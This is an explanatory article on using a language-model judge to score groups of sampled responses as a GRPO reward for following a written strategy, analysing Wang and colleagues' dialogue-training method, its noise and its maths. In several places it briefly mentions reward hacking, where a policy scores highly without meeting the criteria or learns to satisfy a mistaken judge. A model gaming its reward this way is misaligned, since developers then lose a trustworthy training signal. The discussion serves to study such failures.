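# Listwise LLM scoring of sampled responses as a reward for following a strategy

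## Judges, groups of responses and strategies

In listwise scoring, a language model acting as a judge reads several responses that another model wrote to the same prompt. It reads them in a single call and gives each one its own score, for instance from 1 to 5. Developers can use those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour the kinds of output that earn higher rewards. If the judge scores how well each response carries out a plan written beforehand, the reward favours responses that follow the plan. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained a dialogue model partly in this way in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*.

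In that turn, the speaker has lately given most of their attention to a new friend, and an old friend, Sophia, probably feels neglected. The speaker wants to reassure her without comparing the two friendships. Before replying, the model writes a strategy, a short text that specifies what the next response should do, how, and to what effect. Here the strategy is to greet Sophia warmly, acknowledge her feelings, bring up a shared memory, propose a plan and ask for her thoughts, in order to rebuild trust. In the reply, the speaker tells Sophia how much the friendship means, recalls a hike where the two got lost and found a hidden waterfall, suggests a weekend trip or a game night, and asks what she thinks.

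The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the actions are responses. Because the policy is probabilistic, it can produce many different responses to the same prompt and strategy. A set of k responses sampled this way is a candidate group, and training requires a numerical score for each response in it. Suppose k is 8 and the waterfall reply is response A. Response B might ignore Sophia's feelings and cheerfully propose a game night on Friday. Response C might acknowledge that she is hurt and then explain that the new friend is easier to make plans with.

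### Why a model does the grading

A program can check a maths answer against a key and run code against tests. No such check exists for the reply to Sophia, because many different replies would be good and a reply can be warm and tactless at once. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about writing and roleplay, where quality has several interacting dimensions that nobody can specify completely, so training methods give a judge model written criteria and use its verdicts as the reward. Human graders could judge better in some cases, but not at the volume involved. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on training a model in mathematics, reports sampling 64 outputs per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, or about nine million outputs in one pass.

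The grader can be a reward model, which learns a scoring function from examples of human or machine preferences, or a general-purpose model that receives its criteria in the prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that a prompted judge can move from one evaluation task to another because each request includes the criteria. This works well for strategies, which change at every turn of a conversation, because a developer only has to paste the new strategy into the prompt. However, a prompted judge's output may depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of its own sampling. Li and colleagues also stress the danger of reward hacking, in which a policy under training finds ways to score highly without doing what the criteria were meant to capture.

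### Four ways to ask the judge

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response per call. For Sophia, the judge reads the conversation so far, the strategy and response A, then returns a score such as 4. It scores response B in a second call, and scoring all eight responses takes eight calls. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judge models on programming tasks, describes a common arrangement in which the judge writes a rationale before giving a score, typically on a scale such as one to five. Because the judge never sees A next to B, its scoring standard has to come from the prompt and its own training.

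Pointwise scores on a short scale often tie. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judge models grade 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, slightly under four per prompt, and varied only the verdict format. With 1–5 scores, the top score was tied for 60–66% of prompts. A 0–100 scale reduced this to 40–47%. The reduction was smaller than the number of available scores would suggest because the judges mostly gave multiples of five.

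In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Eight responses make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. To get one number per response, a developer has to combine the verdicts. Gondara and colleagues mapped five possible verdicts, from a strong win to a strong loss, to win probabilities (0.88 for a strong win, 0.5 for a tie) and averaged these over a response's matches. If a response strongly won four of its seven matches, tied two and strongly lost one, its score would be about 0.66.

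Twenty-eight calls are enough only if the order of the responses doesn't affect the judge's verdict, and with some judges it does. Gondara and colleagues had three judges compare a response with itself, so that "tie" was the only sensible verdict. Two returned a tie in at least 95% of cases, but the third did so in 42.3% and tended to favour the first response. The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders, which doubles the count to 56. Gondara and colleagues used one order in their own all-pairs tournament, which left the top score tied in only 4 to 10% of prompts. Its top choices still matched the reference grades less often than those from plain 1–5 scores did, and fewer ties help little if position in the prompt breaks them.

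In listwise scoring, the judge reads the conversation, the strategy and all eight responses in a single call and returns a score for each response, perhaps with a sentence or two of reasons. It can consider C's tactless explanation when scoring A, and it can still give A and another good response the same 5. Because a 1–5 scale has only five possible scores, at least two of the eight responses must share a score.

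Listwise ranking also takes one call over the whole group, but the judge returns an order, such as A first, then F, down to C in eighth place. The order usually doesn't allow ties, and it doesn't show how much better one reply is than another. Eight excellent replies and eight hopeless ones would both be ranked from first to last, so a reward computed from rank would treat the two groups identically.

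| Format | What the judge reads in one call | What it returns | Calls for k = 8 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | one response | one score | 8 | yes |
| Pairwise comparison | two responses | the better one | 28, or 56 in both orders | if the prompt offers a tie |
| Listwise scoring | all eight responses | eight scores | 1 | yes |
| Listwise ranking | all eight responses | an order | 1 | usually not |

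The number of calls is only a rough guide to compute, since the single listwise prompt is long. But each pointwise or pairwise call repeats the conversation and the strategy, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of k. At k = 16, pairwise scoring would take 120 calls, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, while pointwise scoring would take 16 and listwise scoring would take one.

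Many studies of "listwise" judges study ranking rather than scoring. *JudgeStealer* defines listwise evaluation as ordering a set of responses from best to worst, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tests "listwise ranking", which it treats as usable only when the aim is to infer an order. Results from ranking studies apply to listwise scoring by analogy, because the judge reads the same kind of prompt, but the judges in those studies had to put one response above another even where a scoring judge could have given both the same score.

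### From scores to training

The algorithm that usually turns such scores into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response receives a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group and makes the better-than-average responses more probable and the worse-than-average ones less so. The comparison is the advantage:

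$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all k responses in the group. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero when every response has the same score. The advantage is positive when a response's reward is above its group's average, so a score of 4 gives a positive advantage in a group that averages 3 and a negative one in a group that averages 4.5.

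PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead. It clips the change in each token's probability to limit how far one batch of scores can move the policy, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

When a response gets a single score at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the waterfall reply scores well, the greeting, the memory and the closing question all become more probable, whichever of them raised the score. The algorithm can separate their effects only over many samples, as replies with and without a given element score above or below their group's average, which is one reason the number of samples matters. *Reinforcement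 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

GRPO does not require a judge that reads the whole group. In EvoRS, each judging component grades one response at a time, and the responses are compared only when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Listwise scoring adds an earlier comparison inside the judge's prompt, where the presence of response C may change the score for A. Whether this improves the scores or distorts them is an empirical question.

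### Followed, good, or successful

A judge looking at the turn with Sophia could answer at least three different questions, which are easy to confuse.

The judge scores whether a response followed the strategy, and that score is the strategy-following reward. To give it, the judge needs the strategy, the response, and enough of the conversation to understand them. Response A followed the strategy because it included the greeting, the memory, the plan and the invitation. Response B proposed a plan but left out the other three.

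A judge can assess whether a strategy is good before any response exists, by predicting how the conversation would go if the speaker followed it. A response can deserve a high score for adherence even when the strategy is bad. If the strategy were to tell Sophia how much fun the new friend is, for example, a response could follow it faithfully and wreck the friendship.

The goal-completion reward is the judge's score for the question "Did the response bring the speaker closer to the goal?" Here the answer depends on Sophia's trust, and the judge can estimate it without seeing the strategy. This reward can easily disagree with adherence. If Sophia dislikes emotional talk, B's breezy invitation may be what restores her trust, and B then makes progress towards the goal while ignoring its instructions. A could also do everything the strategy asked for without winning Sophia over. Wang and colleagues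 put the three questions to their judge in separate prompts and use the answers as separate rewards.

### Rewarding obedience

The case for rewarding a model for following a plan, rather than for its results, comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits an agent into a high-level policy that sets subgoals and a low-level policy that tries to meet them. Dayan and Hinton gave an early version in the 1990s in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They divided a maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for each region. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

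Under Dayan and Hinton's "reward hiding" rule, a manager rewards its subordinate for doing as told, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. A subordinate told to go south is rewarded for going south even if the goal lies north, and it gets nothing if it disobeys and happens to reach the goal. This lets the lower level become competent while the upper level is still giving bad orders, so the skills are ready once the upper level improves. In the maze experiment, the hierarchical learner was slower than a standard one at first and much faster later, and the same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. A drawback they noted is that the lower level has to learn to satisfy every order it might receive, including those that are never useful.

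Later systems softened the rule of reward hiding. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-part network for video games in which a Manager outputs a direction and a Worker chooses the moves. The Worker gets an extra reward, which is high when the network's internal description of the game shifts in the direction the Manager set. It is trained to maximise a weighted sum of this reward and the game's own reward. In Sophia's case, reward hiding would credit response A for carrying out the strategy however she reacted, and would leave the blame for a bad reaction with whoever wrote the strategy. The softer version would also give some weight to her reaction.

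The analogy doesn't extend to how the reward is computed. In the maze, a program can check whether the agent went south. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the low-level policy controls a simulated robot and earns its reward by matching the position and orientation of its torso and limbs to the goal, which a program can also measure. "Acknowledge Sophia's feelings" has no coordinates to measure, so a language model's judgment replaces the distance formula. The low-level policy then learns to satisfy that judgment, even where it is wrong.

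Wang and colleagues cite this line of work as their inspiration and say their reward evaluates "policy alignment". By this they mean agreement between the response and the high-level plan, not whether an AI system shares human values.

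## How the strategy-following reward is built

Wang and colleagues call their system Think-Strategy-Response. It uses one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for both levels of the hierarchy. The model generates a strategy from a first prompt and a reply from a second, and each training step updates it on both. The researchers test the system on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private social goals talk for up to 20 turns. The training scenarios come from a companion collection that doesn't overlap with the test.

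### Writing a strategy and choosing one

The first prompt contains the scenario, the characters' backgrounds, the speaker's goal and the conversation so far. The model reasons about the current turn and its likely short- and long-term effects, then writes the strategy in 20 to 50 words, including any points to watch, such as protecting privacy or avoiding conflict.

The second prompt repeats the situation and adds the strategy. It leaves out the reasoning because Wang and colleagues regard the strategy as a distillation of it and are concerned by reports that too much reasoning text hurts performance. The model responds with an action, which is usually speech but can also be a gesture, a physical act, silence or leaving.

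This second prompt is fairly lenient about the strategy. It still includes the speaker's goal, and it instructs the model to "refer to" the strategy and pay attention to "some key points in it". A reply that pursues the goal directly and skips half of the strategy would arguably comply, so the reward has to provide most of the incentive to carry out the whole strategy.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that GPT-4o had written in the same two-stage format. They then had the fine-tuned model hold conversations and split these into single turns to use as starting points. From each conversation, they kept all of the first six turns at which the speaker had not yet reached the goal, two later turns at which the speaker still had not reached it, and one later turn at which the speaker had. They counted a goal score of 8 out of 10 as reaching the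 goal.

At each starting point, the policy writes eight strategies. The judge reads all eight in one prompt, predicts how the conversation would end if the speaker followed each one, and scores each predicted outcome from 0 to 5. It subtracts one or two points for each of several side effects, such as leaking a secret, breaking a social rule or damaging a relationship. In a separate prompt, it scores each strategy from 0 to 2 for completeness, with one point for specifying an action and one for specifying what the action should achieve. The policy then writes eight responses for the strategy with the highest combined score, and these form the candidate group for the strategy-following reward.

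All eight strategies also get a trial. The policy writes one response to each, and the strategy receives credit for the progress that its response makes towards the goal. Wang and colleagues compute an advantage for the judge's predictions and another for the trial results, and combine them:

$$A^{\text{strategy}} = \alpha A^{\text{content}} + (1 - \alpha) A^{\text{trial}}$$

The best results came with α = 0.4, which gives the trial slightly more weight than the prediction. But the trial does not affect which strategy is selected. If the judge predicts a good outcome for a strategy whose trial response is poor, that strategy can still be the one for which the policy samples eight practice responses.

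The policy practises following only the strategy that the judge rated highest of eight, whereas the lower level in Dayan and Hinton's maze had to learn to carry out every order it might get. The policy therefore gets little practice in carrying out bad strategies, at least when the judge's predictions are accurate. The strategy's reward contains no term for how closely the eight responses followed it, so the policy is not directly rewarded for writing strategies that are easy to follow.

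### What the judge reads

Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigns all of these scores. Wang and colleagues chose a judge different from the policy model to prevent reward hacking and reduce bias. A separate judge avoids the risk of a model favouring its own style, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 22 October 2025 as the retirement date for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so anyone repeating the training now needs another judge, which makes the reward hard to reproduce exactly.

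The judge scores adherence from the two characters' names, the conversation so far, the strategy and the eight responses. The prompt has no field for the speaker's goal or background, so the judge can only assess whether a response will "work" by the objective written into the strategy, such as rebuilding Sophia's trust.

Wang and colleagues define alignment with the strategy in two parts. The first is coverage, meaning whether the response includes the content the strategy called for, in the right style, and attends to points such as protecting someone's privacy or guiding the other person's reply. The second is how likely the response is to have the strategy's intended effect. The judge is to compare the strengths and weaknesses of all eight responses in the same context, in a "listwise evaluation". For each response, it writes two to four sentences on how the response follows or departs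 from the strategy and on its main strengths and risks, and then gives an integer score. An empty response gets zero. The whole answer must be in JSON, with a reason and a score for each response.

The JSON template puts each reason before its score. Because a language model generates text in order, the judge writes its reasoning about a response before scoring it. Scoring in sequence also means that the eight scores are produced under slightly different conditions. The judge has read all eight responses before it scores the first, but has written about only that one. When it scores the eighth, it also has its seven earlier reasons and scores in context.

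The instruction to compare responses also conflicts slightly with the scoring scale, which describes each level in absolute terms. If all eight responses carry out the strategy very well, the scale implies eight 5s, but a judge that emphasizes comparison might look for small differences and spread the scores out. The prompt doesn't specify which approach to use, and the two produce quite different training signals, since eight equal scores would teach the policy nothing about adherence.

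### Adherence and effect in one number

The levels of the scale combine two kinds of judgment. The table separates them, with the wording condensed from the prompt.

| Score | Match with the strategy | Expected effect and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | completely misaligned | or harmful |
| 2 | low | obvious risks, or too weak to achieve the strategy's goal |
| 3 | moderate | usable, but with limited impact |
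| 4 | high | specific, feasible, low risk, good expected effect |
| 5 | very high, fully matches the strategy's points | highly feasible and likely to have the intended effect |

The two columns often agree, but the scale has no rule for cases where they don't. If a bad strategy called for telling Sophia how much fun the new friend is, a response that did so would deserve a 5 by the middle column and a 2 or less by the right-hand column. The judge is supposed to treat alignment as the primary criterion, which favours a high score. But Wang and colleagues include the likelihood of success in their definition of alignment, so that instruction doesn't fully determine the score.

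Unlike Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, this scale can penalize a response for the strategy's faults, because the judge marks it down for an effect that no faithful response could have avoided. There is a reasonable case for considering the likely effect, since a speaker can follow an instruction like "Acknowledge her feelings" literally while defeating its purpose. A judge who ignored the effect would give full marks to a cold, formulaic acknowledgement. The drawback is that the score isn't purely a measure of adherence, as a 3 could mean that the response left out part of the strategy, or that it included everything and the judge doubted it would work.

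The paper also gives inconsistent score ranges. The main text uses 1 to 5, while the rubric in the appendix and most of the judge prompt use 0 to 5. One line in the prompt's output requirements specifies an integer from 0 to 10, directly above a template that shows 0 to 5.

Some of this is harmless. If the judge doubled all eight scores, GRPO's advantages would stay the same. It would matter if the judge mixed the scales within one answer, say by giving a very good response an 8 and an equally good one a 5. Whether the scale starts at 0 or 1 also matters slightly, because the training code multiplies the score by another factor, and a score of 0 makes the product 0 whatever that factor is. And since 0 and 1 share a description, the judge has no basis for choosing between them, although the algorithm treats that gap like any other.

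In the paper's notation, the strategy-following reward is a function of the strategy and one response. For a listwise judge it is more accurate to write all eight scores as the output of a single call:

$$(f_1, f_2, \dots, f_8) = J(\text{conversation}, \text{strategy}, a_1, a_2, \dots, a_8)$$

Here J is the judge, a_i is response i, and f_i is its score. This notation allows each score to depend on all eight responses and their order.

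### The goal-completion reward

For some groups, Wang and colleagues use the goal-completion reward instead of f_i. The judge reads a conversation along with both characters' goals and gives each character a pointwise score from 0 to 10 for how far they have achieved their goal. It does this once for the conversation before the response and once with the response added.

Let b be the speaker's score before the response and q_i the score after response i. The gain is g_i = q_i − b, and the reward is

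$$r_i^{\text{goal}} = \frac{\hat{g}_i + 1}{2}, \qquad \hat{g}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g_i}{10 - b} & \text{if } g_i \ge 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{g_i}{b} & \text{if } g_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula measures a gain as a share of the points left before the maximum of 10, and a loss as a share of the speaker's starting score. No change gives a reward of 0.5. A response that raises the score from 4 to 6 gains a third of the remaining six points, which gives a reward of about 0.67. Going from 8 to 9 gains half of the remaining two points and gives 0.75, and falling from 8 to 6 gives 0.375. If the speaker starts at 10 and stays there, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation needs a special case.

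The scaling comes from AMPO, a training method for social dialogue that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*. They argue that rewarding the gain from a turn, rather than the level reached, lets the policy account for long-term goals even though it trains on one turn at a time. When they used absolute scores, the model's overall score on the hardest SOTOPIA scenarios fell from 3.54 to 2.91.

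The reason the change matters so much isn't obvious. All the responses in a group start from the same b, so GRPO removes the starting level when it subtracts the group mean. If every response produces a gain, the scaled reward and the absolute score give identical advantages. The advantages differ when some responses gain and others lose, or when the reward is only one factor in a product. AMPO multiplies its goal reward by a factor that falls as answers get longer, so changing the level of the goal reward changes how much the length factor matters. This interaction may partly explain the result.

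Because training uses single turns, the goal evaluator scores the conversation right after the response, before the other character has answered. In the Sophia example, it has to estimate how much trust the speaker has regained without seeing how she reacts to the message. The goal-completion reward therefore depends on a forecast of progress towards the speaker's goal, just as the effect part of the adherence score depends on the judge's forecast of the effect named in the strategy.

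### The variance gate

Wang and colleagues treat goal completion as the main objective and turn to adherence when the goal scores don't clearly separate the responses. Their rule compares the variance of the eight goal scores with a threshold θ:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\text{goal}} \cdot r_i^{\text{rep}} & \text{if } \text{Var}(q_1, \dots, q_8) > \theta \\ f_i \cdot r_i^{\text{rep}} & \text{if } \text{Var}(q_1, \dots, q_8) \le \theta \end{cases}$$

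The rule applies one kind of reward to the whole group, so the algorithm never compares a goal-completion reward, which lies between 0 and 1, with an adherence score of up to 5.

The factor r_i^rep, the non-repetition reward, is 1 minus the overlap between the response and the speaker's previous turn, or 1 on a speaker's first turn. Overlap is the ROUGE-2 F1 score, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share, relative to the length of both. A response with an adherence score of 5 and an overlap of 0.2 gets a reward of 5 × 0.8 = 4. The measure detects copied wording but not the same point repeated in different words.

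The gate requires goal scores for all eight responses, even when the training code then discards them and uses adherence instead. If the code follows the printed prompts, each starting point takes one judge call for listwise adherence and 26 for the other scores: one to predict the outcomes of the strategies, eight for completeness, one for the goal score before the turn, and 16 for the goal scores after the trial and candidate responses.

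The threshold is θ = 0.3. The goal scores are integers, and eight integers that take only two neighbouring values, such as 7 and 8, have a variance of at most 0.25 (or 0.29 with the sample formula). So the group gets the goal-completion reward only if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least two points. Even a two-point difference isn't always enough. For example, one 5, six 6s and one 7 also stay below the threshold.

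### How noisy are the goal scores?

The gate is there because small differences between goal scores may be noise. To check, Wang and colleagues took 50 SOTOPIA conversations of 1 to 20 turns. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote eight different responses for the final turn of each conversation. In the other, they used a single response and made eight copies of the context with trivial edits, such as an extra space, different punctuation or one substituted word. The evaluator scored all eight versions in each set, and Wang and colleagues computed the variance of each set's scores.

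| Variance of the eight goal scores | Eight different responses | Eight trivially edited contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| above 0.6 | 34.6% | 0% |

The edits didn't change the meaning, but they produced variances of up to 0.6. For integer scores, any variance above 0.4 requires two scores at least two points apart, so in a third of the edited sets, an extra comma or a changed word went with a difference of at least two points on a ten-point scale. Nearly two thirds of the sets with different responses had variances in the same range. For those sets, we can't distinguish real differences between responses from noise using the spread of goal scores alone. This is decent evidence that goal scores are often too noisy to rank eight responses to the same turn.

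It is weaker support for the threshold. A cut-off of 0.6 would have excluded every edited set, but θ = 0.3 lets through at least a third of them, even though their whole spread came from edits that didn't matter. Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the best benchmark results among the values they tried. That is a sensible way to set a parameter, but it doesn't show that differences become real at 0.3.

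The percentages also don't fit the description of the test. With 50 conversations, every share would be a multiple of 2%, but none of the non-zero shares reported in the individual bands is a multiple of 2%. The figures for different responses match counts out of 81 (22.2% is 18 of 81, and 32.1% is 26 of 81). Perhaps the chart comes from a different run than the one described in the text. I would not rely on the exact shares, though the general finding that trivial edits change the scores probably still holds.

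Wang and colleagues also tested only the goal evaluator. They ran no similar check on the listwise adherence judge, such as making trivial edits to the conversation or the strategy and comparing the scores. When the goal scores look too close to separate the responses, the gate switches to adherence scores from the same model, whose noise level is unknown. The switch helps if the adherence scores are more reliable than the goal scores they replace, but if they are about as noisy, the policy still learns from noise.

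### One turn, worked through

In another example from the paper's appendix, Donovan is coaching Ava in spelling difficult words and staying calm under pressure. The objective of his next turn is to make her feel competent and motivated. The strategy is to reaffirm what has been building her confidence, give a tip for tricky words, express excitement about their practice session and reassure her of his support. In the published response, he suggests looking for patterns in related words, such as "receipt", "receive" and "reception", and says he is looking forward to Wednesday's session.

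The strategy and that response are real, but the other seven responses and all the numbers below are invented. Suppose the judge gave this strategy 4 for its predicted outcome and 2 for completeness, for a total of 6, the highest of the eight. Donovan's goal score before the turn is 7. The policy writes eight responses, and the published one is number 1.

| Response | Goal score after | Adherence score | Overlap with last turn | Reward |
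|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tip, excitement and reassurance | 8 | 5 | 0.10 | 4.50 |
| 2. The same, largely in last turn's words | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 3. Tip and reassurance, no practice session | 8 | 4 | 0.05 | 3.80 |
| 4. Everything included, but the tip is wrong | 7 | 3 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 5. Warm encouragement, no tip | 8 | 3 | 0.20 | 2.40 |
| 6. A good tip and nothing else | 8 | 2 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
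| 7. A change of subject | 7 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8. Tip and excitement, little reassurance | 8 | 4 | 0.15 | 3.40 |

Six of the goal scores are 8 and two are 7. Their variance is about 0.19, which is below the 0.3 threshold, so the group gets the strategy-following reward. Each response's reward is its adherence score times (1 − overlap). The average reward is 2.85, so training makes responses 1, 2, 3 and 8 more probable and the other four less probable. Response 2 is barely above the average because repetition reduces its reward from 5 to 3. Response 4 did everything the strategy called for but got an adherence score of 3, because a wrong tip is unlikely to improve Ava's spelling. A judge that considered only whether the response followed the strategy might have given it a 5.

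If response 7 were rude as well as off the subject, and its goal score were 5 instead of 7, the variance would rise to 1.0 and all eight responses would get the goal-completion reward. Responses that moved the score from 7 to 8 would earn 0.67 before the repetition factor. Response 6, the bare tip, repeats nothing and would keep the full 0.67, the highest reward in the group. Response 1 would drop to 0.60 because it overlaps slightly with the previous turn, and response 2 would drop to 0.40, below the 0.45 that response 4 would earn with its wrong tip. One bad response would therefore switch the reward for the whole group, even though the strategy and responses 1 to 6 are unchanged. The rewards of the six responses with equal goal scores would differ only because of how much each one repeats.

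## What training does with the scores

GRPO uses only the differences between the scores in a group. If the judge scored all eight of Donovan's responses one point too high, their advantages would stay the same, leaving aside the repetition factor for now. The main theoretical argument for scoring responses together is that some errors may affect every score in a call equally and so cancel out.

### Errors that cancel

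Let t_i be the score that response i deserves for following the strategy. The judge's score is then

$$f_i = t_i + c + e_i$$

where c is an error common to every score in the same call and e_i is an error in that one score. The call error c might arise because the judge happens to read "high alignment" generously this time. An individual error might arise because the judge overlooks Donovan's mention of the practice session. Subtracting the group mean gives

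$$f_i - \bar{f} = (t_i - \bar{t}) + (e_i - \bar{e})$$

and c has disappeared. In pointwise scoring, each response has its own call and therefore its own call error c_i, so the subtraction leaves c_i − c̄ behind. A generous call for response 5 and a strict one for response 1 could reverse their order.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often a judge's errors mislead GRPO. They study travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes, but the calculation applies to any noisy judge. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group average, the probability that its advantage has the correct sign is

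$$P = \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{SNR}}{1 - 1/k}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the errors. Suppose the call error and the individual error each have the same variance as the true scores. With eight separate calls, the SNR is 0.5 and the sign is correct about 78% of the time. In a joint call, only the individual errors count, so the SNR rises to 1 and the sign is correct about 86% of the time.

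That gain depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the call error varies from call to call. A judge that always scores one point too high does no harm even in separate calls. Zheng and colleagues turned off random sampling and had three judges score identical inputs repeatedly. Gemini-3-Flash gave the same score every time, while the other two judges' scores still varied. With a judge as repeatable as Gemini-3-Flash, a joint call has little random call error to remove.

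They also rewrote the plans without changing their substance, such as by discussing the travellers in a different order. For medium- and high-quality plans serving eight people, the rewrites produced about 2.6 times as much score variance as repeatedly scoring the same text. Error caused by a response's wording is part of e_i, and a joint call doesn't cancel it. If adherence judges behave the same way, the formal argument covers only the smaller part of their error.

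The call error also has to shift every score by the same amount, and a short scale can prevent that. If a call scores too high, a 3 may become a 4 and a 4 may become a 5, but a 5 is already the maximum, so the best response loses part of its lead.

Finally, the individual errors must not grow much when the judge reads eight responses instead of one. In the example above, joint scoring stops helping once their variance doubles. The formula also treats the errors as independent, although a listwise judge can see its earlier scores when it writes each new one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) joins several worked solutions into one sequence so that a language model can locate the first mistake in each. It uses joint scoring because other studies found it more reliable, but the earlier solutions and labels act as examples for the later ones, and the paper describes a failure mode that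 this in-context learning causes.

### What a one-point lead is worth

After subtracting the mean, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the resulting advantages for several groups of eight, using the population standard deviation. Using the sample standard deviation would make every advantage about 6.5% smaller.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
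| 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 0.87 | +1.73 for the 5, +0.58 for the 4s, −0.58 for the 3s, −1.73 for the 2 |
| one 5, seven 4s | 0.33 | +2.65 for the 5, −0.38 for the 4s |
| one 5, seven 1s | 1.32 | +2.65 for the 5, −0.38 for the 1s |
| one 2, seven 1s | 0.33 | +2.65 for the 2, −0.38 for the 1s |
| four 5s, four 1s | 2.00 | +1 for the 5s, −1 for the 1s |
| eight 4s | 0 | 0 for all |

When one score differs from seven equal ones, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, however large the gap. This is the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If the seven responses scored 4 and the one scored 5 are equally good, and the judge was off by one point, that error produces a larger advantage than the real lead of the 5 in the first row.

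Such slips may be common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judge models rate the same responses ten times and found that at least 20% of ratings differed from the most frequent one. If eight equally good responses each had an independent 20% chance of a stray score, all eight would get the same score in about 17% of groups. In about a third of groups, exactly one would stray and receive an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65. The study scored responses individually, so the rate could be different when one call scores them together.

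This affects right-or-wrong rewards much less. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight with mixed results, their standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, a factor of 1.51. With integer scores from 1 to 5, it can range from 0.33 to 2, so a one-point difference can count six times as much in one group as in another. The paper trains models to recommend items and considers rewards that average the votes of up to 40 people. A single person's vote can then receive the same advantage as a unanimous one. One training run with averaged rewards diverged, but another, with a control on length, trained normally. The paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

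The problem is that the division gives every group with unequal scores the same total weight. The squared advantages always add up to eight, whether the differences come from the responses or from the judge. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under this normalisation the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

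Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves out the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the main difference between the two. Without the division, the lone 5 among 4s has an advantage of 0.875 and the 5 in the spread group has 1.5, so the larger lead counts for more. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose scores are all equal. That saves computation but doesn't help when a single slip breaks a tie.

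*Uniworld-V2* (2025), on image editing, keeps the division but discards groups that have both a high mean and a low variance. Such a filter could remove the group with one 5 and seven 4s. It would keep the group with one 2 and seven 1s, where the 2 earns the maximum advantage, so training makes that response more likely even though 2 is a poor score for adherence. Early in training this can be useful, because the least bad response may be a step in the right direction. But Wang and colleagues set no minimum score, so if all eight responses miss the main point of the strategy, the policy still learns to imitate one of them unless all the rewards are equal.

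### Where the scale starts

Wang and colleagues multiply each adherence score by the non-repetition factor before computing advantages. Which response gets the higher reward can therefore depend on where the adherence scale starts. Suppose one response has an adherence score of 5 and a factor of 0.7, and another has a score of 4 and a factor of 0.9. Their rewards are 3.5 and 3.6, so the second, less repetitive response gets the higher reward. If the five levels were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same judgments would give rewards of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and the first response would get the higher reward.

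Adding a constant a to every score shows why:

$$(f_i + a)\, r_i^{\text{rep}} = f_i\, r_i^{\text{rep}} + a\, r_i^{\text{rep}}$$

The extra term is larger for responses that repeat less, so a scale with higher numbers puts more weight on avoiding repetition. The paper's inconsistent score ranges could therefore change which response the training favours.

A shared call error has the same effect as the constant a. If the judge scores every response in the group one point too high, multiplying by the overlap factors turns that point into 0.7 for one response and 0.9 for another, so subtracting the mean no longer removes all of it. The effect is usually small, since a one-point call error changes the difference between any two rewards by at most 0.2 when every factor lies between 0.8 and 1. If the overlap penalty were subtracted instead of multiplied, subtracting the mean would again remove the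 whole error.

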